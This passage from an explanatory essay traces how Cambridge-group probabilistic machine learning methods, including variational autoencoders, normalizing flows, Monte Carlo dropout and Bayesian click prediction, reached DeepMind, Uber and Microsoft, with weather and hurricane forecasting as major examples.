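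On a standard set of handwritten digits, their best model had an average negative log-probability of 86.60 on test images, where lower is better. Factor analysis, a simple linear method, scored 106.00, and wake-sleep, an older way of training a generator and a recogniser together, scored 91.3. A deep belief network did better than all three, at about 84.55. The new method was competitive on accuracy, and its main attraction was that it was general and easy to scale.

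Mohamed's Cambridge training may well have helped DeepMind develop this method early, but the company could have read about it within months in a paper by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, who developed the same approach at the same time. Their name for it, the variational autoencoder, became the common one. Danilo Rezende and Daan Wierstra did not come from the Cambridge group. The mathematical identities behind the Gaussian gradients date from 1958 and 1964, and Manfred Opper and Cédric Archambeau used them for Gaussian process regression in 2009.

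### Normalizing flows

A Gaussian is often a poor match for the true posterior, which can be curved or lopsided. Rezende and Mohamed (2015), in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*, built a more flexible approximation from a chain of invertible functions. The algorithm draws z₀ from a simple distribution and passes it through the functions f₁ to f_K in turn. Where a function stretches space, the density falls in proportion, so

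log q(z_K) = log q(z₀) − Σ_k log|det(∂f_k/∂z_{k−1})|.

The determinant measures how much the function f_k expands a small volume around the point. For example, applying f(z) = 2z to a standard normal distribution doubles every distance, so the density at zero halves from 0.399 to 0.199 and the log density falls by log 2, or about 0.69. A chain of nonlinear functions can turn the normal distribution into a much more complicated one, and the formula still gives its exact density.

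With d variables, a general determinant takes about d³ operations, so researchers choose functions whose determinants are quick to calculate. By 2019 there were enough designs for Mohamed, Rezende and three DeepMind colleagues to write a long review, *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick et al., 2019). It covers uses well beyond approximate posteriors, including models that generate data directly.

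Flows have difficulty representing distributions with separate peaks, because a smooth invertible function can stretch a single cluster but cannot split it in two. Variational training makes this worse, as it tends to fit one peak and miss the rest.

### Matthews and annealed sampling

Alexander Matthews, a Cambridge alumnus who helped found GPflow, worked on this weakness at DeepMind. He sought to draw samples from a distribution whose formula is known except for its normalising constant. The usual example is a posterior, whose missing constant is the marginal likelihood.

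Annealing, an older solution, moves samples from an easy distribution to the difficult one through a series of intermediate distributions. If neighbouring distributions are too far apart, a few samples end up with nearly all the weight and the estimates become unreliable. Adding more intermediate distributions fixes this but takes more computing time.

Arbel, Matthews and Doucet (2021), in *Annealed Flow Transport Monte Carlo*, put a normalizing flow between each pair of neighbours. Each stage has four steps:

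1. A flow, trained for that stage, moves every sample towards the next distribution.
2. The algorithm gives each sample a weight that corrects for the flow's errors. With a perfect flow, all the weights would be equal.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, it discards samples with low weights and copies those with high ones.
4. A few random steps, designed to leave the next distribution unchanged, spread the samples out again.

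Each flow has only a short distance to cover, so it is easier to train and less likely to lose a peak. But the method trained each flow in a single pass on a limited set of samples, and the flow could overfit to them. Matthews, Arbel and colleagues (2022) fixed this in *Continual Repeated Annealed Flow Transport Monte Carlo* (CRAFT) by going through the whole series many times with fresh samples. On a problem with 1,024 variables, CRAFT estimated the normalising constant better at every sample size tested, even though the researchers allowed the old method 100 times as many random steps.

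They then tried CRAFT on a model from quantum field theory, in which a field has a value at each point of a 14-by-14 grid, giving 196 variables. For the settings they chose, the distribution at each point has two peaks. They compared four methods over 15 repeats. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which physicists invented for lattice calculations like this one, got stuck in one peak. A flow without annealing was fast but missed some of the peaks. Annealing without flows did much better, and CRAFT reached a given accuracy soonest. The experiment is a proof of principle, because the grid is tiny compared with those in the largest lattice calculations, which run on several supercomputers.

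Matthews wrote his thesis on variational inference for Gaussian processes. He learned, or at least took up, flows at DeepMind, where Rezende co-wrote the 2022 paper, so the method passed from one Cambridge alumnus to another within the company.

### Rainfall up to 90 minutes ahead

Mohamed later applied generative models to weather. In 2021 he was the last author of a study with the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, on forecasting rain up to 90 minutes ahead. Conventional systems shift the current rain according to the estimated wind. Neural networks had recently become better at predicting where light rain would fall, but they blurred their forecasts when the outcome was uncertain, because if a shower might be in either of two places, the forecast with the smallest average error is drizzle in both.

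Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, trained a network to generate sharp alternative forecasts of rain. It takes 20 minutes of radar images and generates the next 90 minutes, with a different forecast for each draw of random noise. Two other networks learn to distinguish real radar from generated radar, one from single images and the other from sequences, and the generator learns to produce radar that they classify as real. A third term in the training loss penalises the generator when the average of several forecasts differs from the observed rain.

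The three neural networks in the study had similar scores on standard accuracy measures, so the team asked 56 Met Office forecasters to each rank the networks' forecasts for 20 episodes of medium or heavy rain from 2019. The forecasters saw the forecasts unlabelled and in shuffled order, alongside what had happened. They put the generative model first in 88% of cases with medium rain and 89% with heavy rain. This is good evidence that its forecasts looked more useful to experts, although ranking past forecasts is easier than making decisions with them on the day. Some forecasters who preferred another system pointed out that the rain in the generative model's forecasts weakened too soon.

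The network is a generative adversarial network, a design from outside Cambridge. Like the 2014 model, it contains hidden random variables, but its training did not use variational inference.

### GenCast and FGN

Forecasts for the next two weeks need an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread represents the range of likely outcomes. Weather agencies usually make one by running a physical simulation many times from slightly different starting points. Mohamed also co-wrote *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) with eleven others. *GenCast* generates the ensemble with a diffusion model trained on 40 years of past weather data. Given the two previous states of the global atmosphere, the model starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a plausible state 12 hours ahead. Thirty of these 12-hour steps make a 15-day forecast, and starting from different noise gives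 a different member of the ensemble.

GenCast produces one 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single Google chip, and with enough chips it can produce the whole ensemble in parallel in the same time. On weather from 2019, it was significantly better than the leading European ensemble, ENS, on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, such as temperature at a certain height five days ahead. Many of these targets rise and fall together, so the results aren't independent, but they still strongly favor GenCast. The team also made minor use of a Gaussian process, to add random variation to an older Google model they needed for comparison.

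GenCast's successor is FGN, short for functional generative network. Its eleven authors include Stratis Markou, a former member of the Cambridge group. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained it directly on a forecast score, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average error, and the second gives credit for spread. Suppose an ensemble has two members, 1 and 3, and the outcome is 2. Both members miss by 1, so the first term is 1. Two draws from the ensemble are equally likely to be the same or to differ by 2, so their average difference is 1 and half of it is 0.5. The score is 0.5, and lower is better. If both members had been 1, the score would have been 1. On average a forecaster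 gets the best score by giving the true probabilities, so there is nothing to gain from exaggerating or hiding uncertainty. (FGN's training uses a version of the formula that corrects a bias in small ensembles.)

The score treats each place separately, so a forecast could score well by having the right chance of rain in every town and still scatter the showers in a pattern that no real storm would produce. FGN gets its variety from 32 random numbers, which alter the network's calculations in the same way across the whole globe. These have to account for all the variation in about 87 million outputs, and FGN's developers suspect that the easiest way for the network to do this is to learn how places vary together.

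In forecasts for 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average, and ran eight times faster. Its tropical cyclone track forecasts three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. Some of that gain came from FGN's shorter time steps, which make storms easier to follow, but a version with 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast for forecasts of two days or more. The paper also reports that some humidity maps have a faint honeycomb pattern, and that one network was discarded and retrained because its forecasts became unstable.

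### Two hurricane seasons

DeepMind extended FGN to predict cyclones directly, and the US National Hurricane Center began using the resulting model in 2025, the centre's first season with AI models of this kind in live operations. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that the average of DeepMind's ensemble was slightly better than the centre's official track forecasts in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it excelled from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The Atlantic comparison leaves out the first two storms because the model was not yet available.

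In an undated National Weather Service interview, *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett calls the official forecast more skilful than any single model. The 2025 track figures don't quite support his claim. Forecasters also had DeepMind's predictions for part of the season, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate people from software.

The model's lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, by 6 September, the model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its forecasts of storm strength were only as good as the official ones, and a weighted combination of several models predicted strength best. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, also varied widely from one run to the next, which makes it harder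 for officials to decide whether to evacuate people.

In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start, Meszaros (2026) reported for NPR in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year. The eastern Pacific had ten, according to Commander (2026) in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, so the 2026 record has much more data on Pacific storms than Atlantic ones.

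*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind made its cyclone model open source in August 2026. The company's newest general weather model, *WeatherNext 3*, produces global forecasts every hour and supplies them to Google Search, Maps and Gemini.

### Is FGN a Bayesian model?

FGN gives probabilities, as the Cambridge group would want, but does not compute a posterior. A fully Bayesian forecast would average over every possible network, weighting each by its probability given the training data. Alet and colleagues write down that average and replace it with four networks, each trained from a different random start. They call the link to Bayesian inference informal. To model the randomness of the weather itself, they train the effect of the 32 random numbers by minimizing the CRPS, without a prior or a marginal likelihood. Other groups had already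 trained several weather models on this score.

One part of FGN does trace back to Mohamed. Each network weight is a fixed value plus a learned multiple of random noise, the same form as z = μ + σε. The FGN paper cites Rezende and colleagues for this method, along with Kingma and Welling's paper and another by Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, and any of the three would have supplied what FGN needed. Markou's authorship is evidence that a Cambridge alumnus worked on the system, but it doesn't show which parts he contributed. Neither Mohamed nor Ghahramani is an author, though the acknowledgements thank both. The evidence that a person brought the method with them is therefore fairly good for DeepMind's generative models of 2014 and 2015, but weak for the hurricane forecasts.

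### Mohamed's work on AI and society

Mohamed also studies how AI affects society and who gets to shape it. He has lectured on decolonising AI. He has also served on the Royal Society's diversity committee and on the oversight board of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. In 2017 he co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, a non-profit that works to strengthen machine learning in Africa, and he chairs its board of trustees.

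## Uncertainty estimates in products at Uber and Microsoft

Uber made Zoubin Ghahramani its chief scientist in March 2017, and six months later it published an account of a production system built on Monte Carlo dropout, one of his methods. He may have brought the method to Uber, but it had been public since 2015, so Uber's engineers could also have learned it from the paper.

### Monte Carlo dropout

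Dropout is an older way to stop a neural network from memorising its training data. At each training step, the computer switches off random units in the network, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, and the network then gives one answer per input. Ghahramani and his doctoral student Yarin Gal left it on and ran the trained network many times on the same input, with different units off each time. They used the average of the outputs as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty.

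Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that this spread comes from an approximate posterior. Switching off units at random is equivalent to setting random columns of the network's weight matrices to zero, which defines a probability distribution q over the weights. An ordinary dropout training step already estimates one part of the variational bound, the average log-probability of the data under q, from one random draw per data point. With a further approximation, the other part, the distance from q to the prior, becomes a penalty on large weights, which most engineers add anyway. By this argument, anyone who had trained a network with dropout had already done approximate Bayesian inference for a deep Gaussian process and only had to calculate the uncertainty.

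The total variance of a prediction is the variance between the runs plus a noise variance 1/τ, where

τ = pl²/(2Nλ).

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, l expresses how smooth the user expects the function to be, N is the number of data points and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights.

Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record. At a point far beyond the data, a network with ordinary dropout confidently predicted a nonsensical value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the same network's prediction was still nonsensical but had a wide error bar. However, the width depended heavily on the network's design. For a network with a different type of unit, they drew the bands at eight standard deviations instead of two to make them visible.

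### Uber's forecasting system

Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, describe a system that ran in production at the company. Lingxue Zhu was an intern from Carnegie Mellon University and Nikolay Laptev worked at Uber. Their network has an encoder, which compresses the recent history of a series into a short list of numbers, and a prediction network, which combines that list with other information such as holidays. They count three sources of uncertainty:

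- **Model uncertainty.** The data don't fully determine the weights. Dropout in the prediction network estimates this.
- **Misspecification.** A new series may look unlike anything in the training data. Zhu and Laptev use dropout in the encoder as well to allow for this.
- **Inherent noise.** Some variation is unpredictable. They estimate it from the network's average squared error on data held back from training, because the formula for τ depends on a guess about smoothness.

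Suppose five runs predict 100, 104, 96, 102 and 98 trips. The mean is 100 and the variance is 8. If the noise variance is 17, the total is 25, the standard deviation is 5, and the 95% interval runs from 90.2 to 109.8. A reading of 109 raises no alarm. With the noise alone, the interval would have ended at 108.1 and the same reading would have woken an engineer. (Uber used a few hundred runs, not five.)

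Zhu and Laptev tested daily trip forecasts for eight cities in the United States and Canada over eight months. Uber's model had an average error of 5.9%, compared with 9.2% for a plain recurrent network and 13.5% for repeating the previous day's figure. Little of the improvement can be credited to dropout, because Uber's model also had the encoder and the holiday information, which the plain network lacked.

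The supposed 95% intervals contained the true figure on 78% of days when dropout was used in the prediction network alone. Adding dropout to the encoder raised this to 91%, and adding the noise brought it to 95%. Coverage in individual cities ranged from 90% in Chicago to 99% in Boston. New Year's Eve, which the company had found the hardest day to predict, had the widest intervals of the six holidays examined.

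Uber also used the intervals to monitor millions of internal metrics for outages. The calculation added less than ten milliseconds per metric. In a trial on 100 metrics with 17 real anomalies, the system caught all 17, and 81% of its alerts were correct, which implies four false alarms. Seventeen anomalies are too few to show that it rarely misses one. Across all metrics, the proportion of correct alerts was 4% higher than with the company's previous method.

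### Did the method come with Ghahramani?

Ghahramani came to Uber through Geometric Intelligence, a start-up founded by the psychologist Gary Marcus. Uber bought it in December 2016 and made its team of 15 the core of a new research unit, AI Labs, according to *Uber Just Promoted This Machine Learning Expert to Its Chief Scientist Role* (Marinova, 2017). Marcus left in March 2017 and Ghahramani took over. In Uber's announcement, Ghahramani called his probabilistic methods "clearly useful" for a business that deals with an unpredictable physical world, but stressed that the company had hired people from many other areas of AI.

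At least two other former members of the Cambridge group worked at Uber AI Labs. Both published on generative adversarial networks, the design DeepMind later used for its rain forecasts, though their own work was not about forecasting. *Bayesian GAN* (2017), which Yunus Saatçi wrote with Andrew Gordon Wilson, replaces the single setting of each network's weights with samples from a posterior. In *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Ryan Turner, Saatçi and others used the network trained to spot generated data to decide which of the generator's outputs to keep.

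Zhu and Laptev were not alumni. They say that Gal and Ghahramani's work inspired their system, and they cite two of the pair's papers and Gal's thesis, but they thank nobody and don't mention AI Labs. Their one social link to AI Labs is that Laptev had already written a forecasting paper with Jason Yosinski, who worked there alongside Saatçi and Turner. That earlier model gave no uncertainty estimates, so the link doesn't show that anyone at the lab suggested dropout.

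The method could have reached Uber through Ghahramani or through the paper that described it. Uber published *Engineering Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction at Uber* (2017) on 6 September, nine months after Ghahramani's team arrived, so he may well have encouraged the work and helped the method get adopted. Only the route through the published paper is documented, though, and the method is simple enough that an engineer could implement it from the published description alone.

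Uber closed AI Labs in May 2020, when the pandemic had cut its ride business by about 80%. Abril reported in *Uber's new plan* (2020) that the company was dropping most things other than rides and deliveries. Ghahramani went on to Google.

### Objections to Monte Carlo dropout

Ghahramani himself was one of the early critics. While he was at Uber, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) showed in *Variational Bayesian Dropout: Pitfalls and Fixes* that the theory was flawed. Each unit is either on or off, so dropout puts all its probability on a limited set of weight settings. Ten units allow only 1,024. The true posterior is spread over a continuum and gives any such set a probability of zero, which makes the divergence between the two infinite, so training can't be minimising it. They proposed a modified divergence that avoids the problem and rescues part of the theory, but the flaw means that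 the original justification did not prove that the spread is right.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) raised a more practical problem in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If an engineer copies every data point a thousand times, a Bayesian model treats the copies as new evidence and becomes more certain. Dropout training minimises an average over the data points, which doesn't change when they are all copied, so the trained network and the spread of its predictions stay the same. A program that uses this spread to decide what to explore therefore can't distinguish one observation from a thousand identical ones.

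This holds only if the engineer doesn't change the dropout rate or the weight penalty. Under Gal and Ghahramani's formula, the weight penalty λ should fall as the number of data points N rises, so an engineer who follows it will get a different network from the larger dataset. Engineers can also let the network learn its dropout rates from the data. Osband and colleagues accept that this helps, but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast the spread will approach the correct value.

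The most precise objection to dropout's uncertainty estimates came from Cambridge. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Burt and colleagues, including Richard Turner, proved that in a network with one hidden layer the variance can't rise between two well-measured regions. In their setting, dropout affects only the hidden units. Each unit's output is either zero or a straight line, and the unit adds variance in proportion to the square of that output, which is a curve that never bends downwards. The sum of these curves never bends downwards either, so the variance at any point between two others is at most the larger of theirs. For example, if the standard deviation of a temperature estimate is 0.1 degrees at both ends of a road, where there are thermometers, it can't exceed 0.1 degrees anywhere along the unmeasured middle.

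Foong and colleagues also proved that networks with two or more hidden layers can in principle represent any pattern of variance, but they found that training doesn't produce the right one. Between two clusters of data, deeper networks with dropout were often overconfident by a factor of ten. With another common form of variational inference, training moved away from a good solution even when it started from one.

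They also let each model use its uncertainty estimates to choose which points to measure in a dataset on ship engines. After 50 choices, a one-layer dropout network had an error of 0.69, compared with 0.22 when it learned from randomly chosen points. For the matching Gaussian process, choosing points reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.04. The Gaussian process is the infinitely wide version of the same network with exact inference, so the problem was the dropout approximation, not the model.

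Recent tests of Monte Carlo dropout have had mixed results. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) left a gap in the training data for a simple curve. The error bars of a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network widened in the gap, while dropout's stayed about the same everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts gave a more sensible pattern but required training several networks. The team used small networks with a fixed dropout rate and says more experiments are needed before rejecting the method outright.

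Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, got a better result with learned dropout rates. A network predicted how far a car's bumper beam would buckle in a crash, and its uncertainty bands contained the correct curve at every time step in all five test simulations. An ensemble of ten networks, usually the stronger method, produced bands that were much too narrow. Five test runs from a two-variable design problem are limited evidence, and full coverage suggests that dropout's bands were somewhat too wide. In a benchmark on photographs, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found that ensembles were clearly better than a single ordinary network at recognising unfamiliar kinds of image. Monte Carlo dropout is still widely used across deep learning, according to *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026).

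For Uber, the objections matter more on unusual days than on ordinary ones. Uber corrects the average width of its intervals with held-out data, so coverage can be about right even if dropout's contribution is wrong. But the correction is the same size for every input, so it can't widen the interval specifically for a pattern the network has never seen, which is what Uber wanted dropout in the encoder to do.

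### Wilson and exact Bayesian networks

Andrew Gordon Wilson has responded to poor approximations by arguing for better ones. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) starts from the fact that a large network has far more weights than the data can determine. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. A Bayesian average combines the predictions from all these settings instead of using just one, as standard training does, and it helps most when the predictions differ.

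Deep ensembles average the predictions of networks trained from different random starts. Wilson and Izmailov argue that an ensemble is a good approximation to the Bayesian average because its members land in different regions of high posterior probability, while a typical variational approximation covers only one. Many researchers regarded ensembles as a rival to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov's method, MultiSWAG, fits a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble to cover some of the variation within each region as well.

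In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's AI chips to find out what an accurate posterior would do. The algorithm draws samples that approach the true posterior if it runs long enough. On one set of small photographs, it took as much computing as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. That is too much for a product, but the team could compare faster methods with the results. The Bayesian network did better than an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary test images. The ensemble's predictions were closer to the Bayesian network's than those from standard variational inference were, which supports Wilson's argument.

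The team then blurred the test images or added noise, and the Bayesian network came last of the five methods. On heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single network with standard training.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights attached to them therefore have no effect on the training data, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and every sample gives them random values. If noise makes a corner pixel nonzero in a test image, those weights pass random signals to the rest of the network. Standard training avoids this because the penalty on large weights pushes the unused ones to zero. The same problem arises with any fixed linear relationship between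 the inputs, and such relationships are common in real datasets. A prior that keeps the affected weights small reduced the problem.

Many approximations that need less compute avoid this problem. Monte Carlo dropout should too, because it uses the same penalty, and dropping a weight that is already zero has no effect. A more accurate posterior can therefore make a product less reliable if the prior is poorly chosen for cases the training data didn't cover.

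### Predicting clicks on Bing

Microsoft had a Bayesian model in a large product years before Uber did. Thore Graepel, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Thomas Borchert and Ralf Herbrich described it in 2010 in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising in Microsoft's Bing Search Engine*. Bing used the probability that a user would click on an advertisement to choose which advertisements to show and what to charge.

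The model avoids the difficulties of neural networks by being much simpler. Each feature, such as a particular advertisement or search term, has one weight, and the model holds a Gaussian belief about it with mean μ and variance σ². For a given search, let m be the sum of the means of the features present, and let s² be the sum of their variances plus a fixed noise variance. The predicted probability of a click is Φ(m/s). After the user clicks (y = 1) or doesn't (y = −1), each weight present changes as follows:

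μ ← μ + y(σ²/s)·v(t)

σ² ← σ²[1 − (σ²/s²)·w(t)]

where t = ym/s, v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t) and w(t) = v(t)(v(t) + t). The function v is large when the outcome was a surprise, so surprises move the means further.

Suppose a familiar search term has mean −1 and variance 0.01, a new advertisement has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. The model predicts a 24% chance of a click. If the user clicks, the advertisement's mean rises by 0.91 and its variance falls to 0.62, while the search term's mean rises by only 0.009. If the user doesn't click, the advertisement's mean falls by 0.29, a smaller change because that outcome was more likely. The model changes its most uncertain estimates the most, and it doesn't need to reprocess old data.

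Bing used the algorithm for its live search advertising, and the paper includes results from the production system. Users can only click on advertisements they see, so a model that always shows the advertisements it currently rates highest gets no click data on the others. Graepel and his co-authors suggested using the uncertainty to address this too, by drawing each weight at random from its Gaussian. A new advertisement with uncertain weights then occasionally gets a high score and may be shown.

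The link with the university's group is weak. The update rule comes from expectation propagation, an approximation method by Tom Minka. It closely resembles the rule in TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel built at Microsoft to rate Xbox players. Their laboratory was in Cambridge but belonged to Microsoft. Quiñonero Candela had worked with Carl Rasmussen on Gaussian processes, but his guest lectureship at the university came two years after the Bing paper.

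Quiñonero Candela and Herbrich took the Bing algorithm with them to Facebook, where in 2014 they and their colleagues published a comparison of it with ordinary logistic regression for predicting clicks. The two were about equally accurate, but logistic regression needed half the memory because it stores no variances.

### Aurora and neural processes

Wessel Bruinsma did his doctorate on neural processes in the group, under Turner. He then joined Microsoft Research, where he became one of the main developers of Aurora, an AI model of the atmosphere and oceans.

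Like a Gaussian process, a neural process takes any number of observations at any locations and predicts a value with an error bar at any other location. It learns to do this from many related datasets, without a hand-chosen kernel. In the version that Bruinsma developed with Turner, Foong and others, the algorithm spreads the observations onto a regular grid and adds a second layer that records where the observations are. An image-processing network then works on the grid, so moving all the observations ten kilometres east moves the predictions by the same amount.

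Cristian Bodnar, Bruinsma and their co-authors, again including Turner, trained Aurora, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of weather and climate data (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2025). They then adapted it to separate tasks with smaller amounts of data. It beat the existing numerical models on 92% of targets for detailed ten-day weather forecasts, 86% for ocean waves and 74% for air pollution. It also predicted tropical cyclone tracks up to five days ahead better than seven forecasting centres did. Running Aurora takes a tiny fraction of the computing that the numerical models need, although training it took a lot.

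Aurora gives a single forecast without error bars. Its training minimises the average absolute error, and it has no posterior or neural process. Bruinsma probably drew on his experience at Cambridge of building networks for irregular scientific data, but such experience is hard to trace in a finished system. His doctoral work is easier to find in Aardvark Weather, a model that Turner's Cambridge team published the same year with Bruinsma as a co-author. Aardvark forecasts directly from satellite, balloon and weather-station readings, and uses techniques from neural processes to put those scattered readings onto a grid.
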